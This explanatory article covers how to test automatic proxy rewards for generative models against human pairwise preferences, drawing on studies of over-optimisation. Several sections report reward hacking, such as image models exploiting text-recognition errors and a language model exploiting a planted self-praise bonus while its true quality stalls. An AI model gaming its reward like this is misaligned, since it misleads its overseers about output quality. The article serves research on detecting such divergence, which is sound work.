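# Testing an automatic reward against human preference: pairwise comparisons, tie options and small panels

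## Why an automatic reward needs a check by people

Human preference testing checks whether people like an AI model's outputs better after developers have trained the model to raise an automatic score. It concerns generative models, which turn a written request (the prompt) into text, an image or recorded speech. Developers first train such a model to imitate a very large collection of examples. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

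A *proxy reward* is an automatic score that stands in for human judgement of quality. Developers use one because people take too long to judge outputs themselves. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a speech model on 1.6 million text prompts, far too many for any group of listeners to judge the resulting speech. The *starting model* is the model before training on the proxy reward, and the *optimised model* is the model after it. A *divergence* occurs when the proxy reward rises while human preference stalls or falls. The direct way to look for one is to show people outputs from both models and ask which they prefer.

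### Three kinds of proxy reward

The score closest to human judgement comes from a *reward model*. Gans (2026) describes how one is trained in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model trains on those picks until it can predict them. It then returns a single number for any output, including outputs nobody has looked at. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfect reward model at best correlates with how well a chatbot serves its users. The people whose picks trained the reward model never saw what the optimised model would later produce.

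Images that contain writing allow a more mechanical score. A text-recognition program reads the letters in the image, and a formula compares them with the letters in the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that each asked for a sign with a given wording. Their reward was

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_ref is the number of characters in the requested wording and N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A sign that should read COFFEE but reads COFEE is one edit from its target and earns 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Training raised text accuracy, which Liu and colleagues measured with this same formula, from 59% to 92%.

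The reward is reliable only if the recognition program reads the lettering in the image correctly. In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that these programs often return the correct letter where the image shows a malformed one, because the surrounding word makes the correct letter likely. The programs also tend to skip blurred or distorted patches. Both errors reduce the edit distance and inflate the reward. Even perfect recognition would leave a larger problem, because the score depends only on the lettering, as Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. The rest of the picture can get worse without lowering the score.

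Synthetic speech has a similar automatic reward, based on the transcription error rate. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program counts the wrong, missing and extra characters and divides by the length of the intended text. Shin and colleagues rewarded a low error rate and added a second term for how probable the generated speech was. Neither term measured pitch or phrasing. Training cut the error rate from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the voice became more monotone. When 27 listeners compared recordings from nine systems, the optimised model came last. It scored 754, against 1,150 for the starting model, on an Elo scale (the system that ranks chess players from their wins and losses). The listeners cast 596 votes, only about 17 for each possible pairing if the votes spread evenly, so the ratings are imprecise, but a gap of almost 400 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

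### Why a good score can go bad under training

In the method of Liu and colleagues, the model produces a group of outputs for one prompt. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable, and repeats the cycle with new prompts. Because the procedure uses only the scores, an output that scores well through a quirk of the scoring program is reinforced in the same way as one that scores well because it is good.

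Developers often train with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gans's formula for the result, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a large λ, the model hardly changes. As λ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the output with the highest reward.

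A score can track quality well on ordinary outputs and still fail once a model is trained to maximise it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true objective over the behaviour of the starting model. This excludes scores that were unrelated to quality from the start. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the starting model did. In the paper's traffic simulation, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. Training on it produced self-driving cars that blocked the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them stood still. Human drivers almost never do this, so it barely affected the original correlation.

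In everyday use, the term is a little looser and covers any case in which a model gains score by exploiting flaws in the reward. Divergence is broader still, because human preference can stop improving without any exploit. All of these differ from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert stresses that an over-optimised model does improve on the proxy, even on new prompts, and that the fault lies in what the proxy measures. Testing the model on fresh prompts with the same score will therefore not expose the problem.

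### An example with three outputs

Gans gives an example small enough to check by hand. For some prompt, the starting model can produce three outputs. Each has a true quality and some amount of a spurious feature that the reward favours. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

| Output | Probability before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
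| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks excellent. It correctly ranks the first two outputs, which make up 98% of what the model produces, and its probability-weighted correlation with quality across all three is about 0.88. Average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. But the reward is highest for the third output, which is the worst of the three and appears only 2% of the time.

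Putting these numbers into the formula for the new probabilities shows what happens as the penalty weakens:

| Penalty strength λ | Share of third output | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to zero | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The reward rises in every row, so anyone who watched only that column would have no reason to stop training. Quality rises at first, because light training mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, and then collapses. Human preference has similarly risen and then fallen when researchers measured it at increasing strengths of training.

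Real image models have also scored higher on an automatic reward while people judged their images to be worse. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the Flow-GRPO method with a text-recognition reward to Stable Diffusion 3. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but twelve expert evaluators, comparing images in pairs, rated the optimised model below the starting model on both aesthetics and image quality. When the reward was PickScore, a model trained on a large collection of people's choices between images, the score also rose while judged image quality fell.

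Liu and colleagues, who invented the method, had reported very little reward hacking. They found no decline on four *held-out metrics*, which are automatic scores not used in training. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because Mao and colleagues used a different starting model and list a version with the penalty separately, at an accuracy of only 0.80. They were also promoting a rival method. However, the two studies used different kinds of check. A held-out metric is itself an automatic substitute for human judgement and can also miss some flaws. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes image rewards as inherently partial, each built to capture one aspect of quality. Agreement among several such scores is reassuring only if they miss different flaws. Han and colleagues added a human comparison to their image study because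 reward models could not settle whether better scores meant better images.

### Asking people to compare

That check is usually a *pairwise comparison*. A person, called a *judge*, sees one prompt and two outputs and answers A, B or tie. Each answer is one *vote*. To test a proxy reward, researchers take one output from the starting model and the other from the optimised model.

Instead of comparing outputs in pairs, judges could score each one from 1 to 5. But people use scales differently, so one judge's 3 may be another's 4. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated how well captions fitted images. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference scores, but the ratings of any two people correlated at only about 0.65. Averaging hides such differences when there are many judges, but may not when there are only three or four.

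*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) tested ratings against pairwise comparisons. A hundred people watched videos of an animated figure gesturing as it spoke, and each judged how human-like the movements were, both on a five-point scale and by choosing left, right or equal. The average answer of twelve people had a reliability of 0.77 with comparisons and 0.62 with ratings. A comparison took about 25 seconds and a rating page about 31, though only the comparison page let people play both videos at once. The two formats gave moderately similar rankings of the videos and led to the same conclusions about which systems differed.

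Comparisons have a real but modest advantage over ratings. They remove the need for every judge to share the same private scale, but individual judges are still unreliable. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, single judges reached 0.23 with comparisons and 0.14 with ratings. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that people also rush, guess or lose focus.

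Pairwise votes don't measure absolute quality. Wolfert and colleagues observe that if one system is poor and the other very poor, the poor one can still win by a wide margin. This limitation is tolerable when testing a proxy reward, because the aim is to find out whether training made the outputs better or worse. It matters more to someone deciding whether to release the model.

A pairwise vote also doesn't record how much better one output is than the other. Suppose the optimised model's output is slightly better on 95 out of 100 prompts and unusable on the other 5. The model may win 95% of the votes, although many users would prefer the starting model. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports this weakness from experiments with automatic rankings, where pairwise comparison could still favour systems that made rare but serious errors. It recommends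 filtering out such cases or using several measures.

### Counting the votes

Take an invented study with 100 votes. The optimised model wins 34, loses 46 and ties 20, so its win, loss and tie shares are 0.34, 0.46 and 0.20. A vote that picks a winner is a *decisive vote*, and there are 80 of them. Three quantities summarise the result:

- The *win rate*, p, is the share of decisive votes that go to the optimised model: 34/80 = 0.425.
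- The *margin*, δ, is the win rate minus one half: 0.425 − 0.5 = −0.075. A negative margin means that judges who chose a side leaned towards the starting model.
- The *net preference* is the win share minus the loss share, with ties kept in the total: 0.34 − 0.46 = −0.12.

If the proxy reward rose over the same training, these votes suggest that it diverged from human preference, though a gap of twelve votes can easily arise by chance.

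Win rate counts only decisive votes, whereas net preference is calculated over all votes, including ties. Suppose a second study also has 100 votes, with 17 wins, 23 losses and 60 ties. The win rate is 17/40, again 0.425, and the margin is again −0.075. But the net preference is −0.06, half that of the first study, because only 40 votes are decisive instead of 80. Net preference equals twice the margin times the share of decisive votes: 2 × (−0.075) × 0.80 = −0.12 in the first study and 2 × (−0.075) × 0.40 = −0.06 in the second. A win rate published without the number of ties therefore doesn't show how often judges had a preference, and what a tie means depends on how the judges understood that option.

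## Choosing comparisons that can reveal a divergence

A model's win rate depends on which outputs it is compared with. The same model may win 80% of decisive votes against poor outputs and 30% against excellent ones, so the choice of pairs determines what the votes measure. A test of a proxy reward can use four kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | Divergence | Agreement | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
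| Optimised model against starting model | People prefer the starting model, or demonstrably have no preference | People prefer the optimised model | The votes are compatible with both a gain and a loss |
| Several strengths of training against one fixed reference | The win rate against the reference levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising | The win rate and the proxy reward rise together | Nearly every version beats the reference, or nearly every version loses to it |
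| Optimised model against a model from a rival training method | No result shows it | No result shows it | Every result, unless the starting model also takes part |
| Pairs on which the proxy reward and another score disagree | People side with the other score | People side with the proxy reward | People split evenly |

Pairwise comparisons can reveal a divergence only if the proxy reward rose on the outputs that the judges saw. Training can raise the average reward over thousands of prompts but leave it flat on the thirty used in a study, in which case the votes can't show whether reward and preference diverge. Scoring the displayed outputs with the proxy reward takes almost no effort and shows whether it rose on them.

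### Before and after training

Comparing the optimised model with its own starting model isolates the effect of training, since nothing else about the two differs. In the speech study, listeners liked the best-scoring model least. When people prefer the starting model, as they did there, training has made the output worse in their judgment. A win rate near one half is harder to interpret, because training may have made no difference to people, or the study may have been too small to detect one. If 40 decisive votes split evenly, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true win rates that fit the votes) runs from about 35% to 65%.

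The automatic reward and human preference can also diverge while the optimised model still beats the starting model. In Gans's example with three outputs, average quality at λ = 0.01 was above the starting model's but had already fallen from its level at λ = 0.1. Comparing only the λ = 0.01 model with the starting model would miss this decline.

The timing of a divergence is hard to predict. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model eight times, each time against a reward with one planted flaw, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six runs the model learned to exploit the flaw, starting between steps 68 and 478, and in the other two it never did. A single comparison at step 200 would have come before the exploitation began in three of those six runs.

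### Several strengths of training against one reference

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed human preference all the way from light to extreme training, in what became the founding experiment on the subject. The task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit in a sentence or two. The starting model had learned to imitate summaries that the posts' own authors had written. A reward model then trained on paid judges' choices between summaries. From its scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers summary 1 to summary 2 is

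1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so a lead of one point means a predicted preference of 73%. This formula makes the experiment unusually easy to read. The reward becomes a predicted win rate, which researchers can set directly beside the actual one.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of this reward model, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tracked the movement by *KL distance* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero before training. It is calculated by dividing the probability the trained model gives each of its outputs by the probability the starting model gives the same output, then averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. It measures only how far a model has moved, whether for better or worse. Judges compared each model's summaries with a fixed reference, the post author's own summary.

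People liked the summaries more after light training. With heavier training, predicted preference kept rising, but actual preference fell behind it and eventually began to decline. The most heavily trained model reached a KL distance of 250, which means that its typical summary was about e²⁵⁰ times as probable as before training, so the starting model would practically never have written it. Several of the published samples describe someone who "stubbornly postponees" something, and most end with "pls halp", though they still convey the gist of the post.

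The paper presents this result as a graph and does not state how many votes lie behind each point. An appendix lists 981, 215 and 208 comparisons with reference summaries for three models trained against the same early reward, at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. But it describes them as training data for the next reward model, so the votes in the graph may be different ones. About 200 votes give a win rate a standard error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large fall but too large to locate a peak exactly.

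The choice of reference helped because it left win rates room to move in both directions. The paper's final small model, trained on a later reward to a KL distance of 18, won 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation won 43%. If the reference had been gibberish, every version would have won nearly every comparison, and a real decline might not have shown. But a reference can also differ from the models' summaries in ways that affect the win rate. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the human authors, and adjusting for length cut their win rate by about five points.

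Judges may also change their standards during a long study. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by mixing pairs of starting-model and reference summaries into most batches. Since neither side of those pairs changed, a shift in the votes would have meant the judges had changed. The rate at which judges preferred one side to the other stayed roughly constant.

### A rival training method

A paper that introduces a training method naturally compares it with an older one, but the winning model may still be worse than the model both methods started from. Suppose judges prefer the starting model to the new method's model in 60% of decisive votes, and to the older method's model in 70%. If preferences are consistent in the way that Elo ratings assume, the new method's model will beat the older method's with about 61% of decisive votes. A study that compared only those two would report a success.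 Mao and colleagues avoided this problem in their image study by including the starting model in the comparison.

Votes between two rival models test whether the proxy reward ranks them correctly. If the model with the higher reward loses, the reward has misranked them, although training may have improved both. KL distance is a poor measure for comparing methods at equal strength. Stiennon and colleagues tried an alternative to reinforcement learning called *best-of-n*, in which the starting model writes n outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. At the same average reward, judges found summaries from the two methods about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point.

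In the same study, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to select summaries from up to 2,048 candidates, using either their reward models or ROUGE, an older score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Judges compared all the selected summaries with the reference summaries, so the votes showed where each reward stopped helping as well as which one did better. The win rate peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE.

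### Pairs on which two scores disagree

Most random pairs reveal little about a reward's weaknesses, because any sensible score ranks them the same way. A researcher can instead look for prompts on which the proxy reward scores the optimised model's output higher, while a held-out metric scores the starting model's output higher. People then choose the output they prefer, and their choices show which score better matches human preference. This makes each vote from a small panel more informative, but the votes no longer measure how good the model is overall.

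Suppose a study has 1,000 prompts, with such a disagreement on 100 of them, and people would choose the optimised model's output on 30 of those 100 and on 540 of the other 900. Judges who saw only those 100 pairs would give the model a win rate of 30%, though its win rate over all the prompts is 57%. The low figure is good evidence that the reward fails on pairs of this kind. To estimate the overall effect, the study also needs a random sample of all the prompts, with its results kept separate.

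Stiennon and colleagues similarly built pairs to separate quality from length. They had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people to choose between the original and the edited version. When the edit made the summary longer, people chose it 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still chose it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. Across all edits the rates were 86% and 84%, so the reward model's bias towards length barely shows in the pooled figures.

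Selecting pairs on which the two scores disagree won't reveal mistakes that both scores make, because the scores agree on those pairs and the judges never see them.

### Stand-ins for human votes

Measuring human preference at many levels of optimisation takes many votes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human voters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores at every stage. The gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed.

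With no human votes to pay for, they could measure this curve closely enough to fit a formula. Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and let the starting model's gold score be zero. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and so a later and higher peak. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The score returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times as far in KL distance. At that point a comparison with the starting model would show no difference, and the researcher would never learn that a much better model had existed along the way. The formula breaks down very close to the start, but it does suggest spacing the tested versions by multiples of KL distance, such as 2, 8 and 32, and not by equal steps.

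Gao and colleagues also found that changing the penalty only changed where on the same curve the model stopped. If that holds generally, versions saved during one training run can replace a series of separately trained models, which takes far less compute. They warn that the finding may depend on their training settings.

Held-out metrics take even less work, because they already exist. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained the image model Janus-Pro against one reward at a time and tracked the other scores. Two of the rewards checked content, one with an object detector and the other with a language model that can read images and test whether the picture matched the prompt. Each rose when the model trained on it, while scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. Training on HPS, a reward model of people's choices between images,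 raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for the requested content.

Another automatic measure contradicted what looks like a clear case of reward hacking. GPT-4o, as an automatic judge on a separate set of prompts, gave every trained version of the smaller Janus-Pro a higher overall score than the starting model. It also rated them higher for realism, although the researchers saw duplicated limbs and warped objects under every reward. Automatic scores alone can't resolve a conflict like this.

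Wang and colleagues used a reward made up of an automatic judge's score for each answer, between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever another automatic judge, running on the same underlying model, detected the planted flaw. They call the score without the bonus the clean score. In the six runs with exploitation, the full reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. To validate the clean score, two of the researchers sampled 24 training steps from different runs, split the grading between them and applied the judge's written criteria. The mean absolute difference between their grades and the clean score was 0.095.

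This is close agreement, but mean absolute error ignores the sign of each error, so it can hide a drift in the judge's scores. A judge that overrated answers by 0.02 early in training and by 0.17 late would have the same mean absolute error over equal numbers of early and late steps, but it would add 0.15 of false improvement. Such a drift is plausible here because the clean score was part of the reward, so training favoured any answer that the judge overrated. Reporting signed errors separately for early and late steps would have been a stronger check, as would using independent graders, since both people were authors of the paper.

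### Why stand-ins miss the same flaws

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on labels from their gold model. If the gold model overrated long answers, the proxies would learn to overrate them too, and a model that became long-winded would score higher on both. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models correlate with one another, and that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

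Separately built scores can share weaknesses too. HPS and PickScore both start from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so if CLIP barely detects some kind of damage, neither score is likely to penalise it. The Janus-Pro researchers tested for such a weakness with 202 pairs of images, each pairing an undamaged image with a visibly faulty one. Eight existing rewards ranked the undamaged image higher in only 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A rise in all eight scores would therefore be weak evidence that the images had stayed undamaged.

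Language models show a similar overlap. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several of them whether the source article supported a given summary. Two of the most capable, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The models tested matched the human labels in only 70% to 74% of cases. If two such models made unrelated errors, they would agree on about 60% of summaries. Some of the extra agreement may come from mistakes in the human labels, but Gehrmann interprets it as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. A second automatic judge therefore adds much less information than a second person.

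Wang and colleagues may have found an example of a shared preference. Their model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, well below the 33.3 of a cleanly trained model. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an automatic judge compares answers in pairs, with 10.5 against 8.5. They suspect that the exploited habits happen to suit that judge.

Shared flaws mostly make a stand-in falsely reassuring, but it can also raise a false alarm. HPS gives high scores to vivid colour, and the object-based rewards led Janus-Pro towards plainer scenes, so HPS scores might fall even if people didn't mind the plainness. Researchers can use stand-ins to choose which versions and prompts people should vote on, or combine human and automatic votes in one estimate, but some votes must come from people who look at the optimised model's outputs.

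### Accuracy before and after optimisation

Developers usually test a reward by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that people chose. For instance, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its image reward with rivals on four fixed collections of human choices. Such a test is quick and repeatable, but the pairs come from models not trained on the reward being tested, and training changes which outputs the reward has to rank.

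Gans's three-output example shows how much the two situations can differ. When pairs of different outputs are drawn from the starting model, the reward ranks about 92% of them correctly, because nearly all consist of the first and second outputs. At λ = 0.01 the second output almost never appears, so almost every such pair consists of the first and third outputs, which the reward always ranks wrongly. Its accuracy is therefore close to zero, even though the reward formula is the same.

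Real rewards decline less dramatically. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs in which both summaries came from the same model. The larger reward model matched judges' choices on 70% of pairs from the starting model and 62% of pairs from the optimised one. But agreement between judges also fell, from 71% to 60%, so at least part of the drop occurred because the optimised model's summaries were harder to tell apart. ROUGE's agreement with judges fell from 57% to 50%, which is chance level. Validating ROUGE only on the starting model's output would not have revealed this. Gehrmann recalls that earlier work that trained on similar word-overlap scores produced high-scoring text that did not read fluently.

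Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the labels in the training data, and let each in turn act as the gold standard for the other nine. For each of the 90 combinations they computed

(G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

where G is the gold score of the starting model, of the model optimised on the proxy, or of the model optimised on the gold standard itself. The result is the share of the available improvement that training on the proxy achieved. Its rank correlation with the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that accuracy ordered the outcomes perfectly. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

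For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome best on pairs that compared a top-ranked response with a middling one, probably because training pushes the model towards the top of the range. Even these correlations may be optimistic, because the gold standard was again a reward model and the ten models differed only through random label errors. A systematic flaw, such as excess credit for length, pushes training in a consistent direction, and a fixed set of ordinary pairs may contain few examples of the responses that result.

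## Asking about several qualities separately

A judge who answers "which is better?" combines every difference between the two outputs into one vote. Suppose a study uses 100 pairs of images that contain signs. In 50 pairs, only the optimised model spelt the sign correctly, and in the other 50 the two models did equally well on spelling. The optimised model's picture looks slightly worse in all 100 pairs. If judges choose the correct spelling in the first 50 pairs and the better-looking picture in the rest, the votes split 50 to 50 and the researcher reports no preference. Separate questions would have shown that the optimised model had 50 wins and 50 ties on spelling, and 100 losses on appearance.

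Raters judging overall quality also tend to give little weight to qualities that take effort to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of texts from several language models from 1 to 5, and a different group to mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and distortions of information in the request lowered it much less, so a model could become less accurate with little effect on its overall rating.

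How much a quality counts also depends on the task. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether image models get real-world facts right, tells judges that a factual error can dominate their overall satisfaction when the task depends on knowledge. In more open-ended tasks, an attractive image may partly make up for a minor error. An overall win rate can therefore change with the mix of prompts, even if the model is no better or worse on any single quality.

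### Choosing the axes

In a test of a proxy reward, people need to vote separately on the quality that the reward measures and on at least one quality that it ignores. The votes on the measured quality show whether people can see the improvement that the scoring program recorded, and the rest show whether training damaged something else.

| Rewarded quality | Unrewarded quality | Likely explanation |
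|---|---|---|
| Optimised model wins | No loss | The reward measures its target well, and training did no visible damage on the other axis |
| Optimised model wins | Optimised model loses | The reward measures its target well, but training harmed something it leaves out |
| No gain | No loss | The model exploited errors in the scoring program, or the gain is too small for people to notice |
| No gain | Optimised model loses | The higher score brought no visible benefit, and the outputs got worse |

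"No gain" and "no loss" here mean that there were enough votes to rule out a sizeable effect.

An overall question is still worth adding because it shows how people weigh the qualities against one another. It can also pick up damage that the separate questions miss because the researcher did not foresee it.

Axes should overlap as little as possible. In *PAST*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of images on five axes, including "semantic alignment" and "prompt responsiveness". When they defined these two axes for an automatic judge on the same task, both definitions covered whether the image shows the requested action. One missing action could therefore lower two scores and look like two separate failures. *KnowVis* separates its axes more clearly. It lowers an image's rating for image quality only if there is a visible defect, such as blurring or a distorted structure,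 and not for a factual error alone.

People also judge some qualities more reliably than others. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Refusals are easy to spot, but finding a factual error may require a search. The same number of votes therefore gives a less certain answer on factuality, and a single agreement figure for the whole study would hide this difference.

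### Text accuracy and visual quality

Han and colleagues asked about several qualities separately in their August 2026 study of image models and text recognition. To build the training data, they had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produce 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts. The text recognition program PaddleOCR scored the lettering, and they used those scores as the reward for picking one winner and one loser per prompt.

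They then compared several ways of training on these pairs. FlowDPO, an existing method, trains the model to reproduce winners more accurately relative to losers. Han and colleagues argue that a model can also meet this relative target by getting worse at reproducing the losers, which can push it away from natural-looking images. Their own method, ThermoDPO-weighted, adds a term that keeps the model close to the winners. A simpler alternative, rejection sampling fine-tuning, trains on the winners alone.

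They measured text accuracy, the rewarded quality, and three held-out metrics. GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear, HPSv3 is a newer version of the HPS reward model, and UniReward is another reward model. At their standard setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image (a guidance strength of 4.5), the scores were:

| Model | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
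| Starting model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO raised the rewarded score by 19% and lowered all three held-out metrics, by 27%, 21% and 5%. A second model, FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, showed the same pattern at the higher of two guidance settings, where text accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.83 while the other three scores fell.

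The pattern depends partly on guidance strength. At 2.0, FlowDPO raised Stable Diffusion's text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93. HPSv3 and UniReward also rose, and only GenEval fell. But the starting model does poorly at 2.0. At 4.5, it scores higher on every held-out metric than FlowDPO does at either strength, so a user who can choose the strength would still lose something on each of those metrics by switching to FlowDPO.

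For the human comparison, Han and colleagues compared ThermoDPO-weighted with several baselines on the first 30 prompts of the test set. A single judge, one of the paper's authors, voted on each pair of images once for text accuracy and once for visual quality, and could declare a tie on either. The instructions defined visual quality as "overall perceptual quality, including realism, coherence, and freedom from obvious artifacts". They defined text accuracy as a better match to the prompt, especially to the requested wording. This definition of text accuracy is broader than what PaddleOCR measures. If a prompt asked for a castle, for example, an image with perfect lettering but no castle could lose to one with a castle and a spelling mistake.

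The judge generally preferred ThermoDPO-weighted on visual quality. Han and colleagues describe it as "competitive" on text accuracy, which could mean it lost slightly. A bar chart shows the percentage of prompts on which it won, tied and lost against each baseline, so readers can calculate both the win rate and the net preference. With 30 prompts, however, a single vote moves a bar by 3.3 percentage points, and the accompanying text includes no confidence intervals or significance tests.

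Every bar also has ThermoDPO-weighted on one side, so the chart does not include the judge's choice between FlowDPO and the starting model. That comparison would test FlowDPO directly for a divergence. The evidence against FlowDPO is the held-out metrics and the authors' observation that its images had visibly deteriorated.

Each comparison received only one vote, so readers cannot calculate how often judges agree. They also cannot tell a firm preference from a slip, because the judge never voted on the same pair twice. All the votes reflect the taste of one author, who had a stake in the result. The published protocol does not mention hiding which model made which image. The study is best read as a systematic record of one author's careful impressions.

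Collecting one vote per pair is less of a problem when the votes come from different people. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses 13,952 comparisons of written arguments, in which crowdworkers voted on logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality and could choose a tie. Each pair had one judge, so agreement between judges is again unknown, but the overall result doesn't depend on one person's taste.

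### How one quality colours another

Asking about two qualities separately does not guarantee two separate judgements. In the *halo effect*, a judge's impression of one quality influences their answers about others. A judge who has just seen a perfectly spelt sign may judge the rest of the picture more favourably.

This can hide a divergence. Suppose judges would choose the optimised model's image 40% of the time on visual quality if lettering didn't influence them, and they choose it 80% of the time on lettering. If a random quarter of the visual-quality votes repeat the vote on lettering, the win rate on visual quality becomes 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%, and the votes no longer show the decline. Conversely, an ugly picture may lose the model votes on lettering, which would make an accurate recognition program look unreliable.

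A correlation between axes doesn't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often occur together. To test for a halo effect, Hosking and colleagues included, among 900 texts, some that the same model had written in response to a different request. These texts should do badly on relevance but contain about as many false statements as the model's other texts. They told judges to mark factual errors regardless of the request. The judges still marked the misplaced texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, though not as more repetitive or worse formatted. Some judges may have thought "factually incorrect" included "wrong answer to this question", but that can't easily explain why they also marked more contradictions.

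In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously. Compared with the researchers' careful marking of a subset, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marking is not a neutral standard. Even so, crowdworkers marked errors more often in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers marked them less often. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. A reward trained on such ratings could teach a model to sound sure of itself, and judges asked about accuracy might then report an improvement.

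People can still tell qualities apart to a useful degree. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared existing human ratings across six text-generation tasks. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation below 0.5, and the highest, 0.76, was between ratings of how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. If a halo effect had determined most of the ratings, the correlations would have been far higher.

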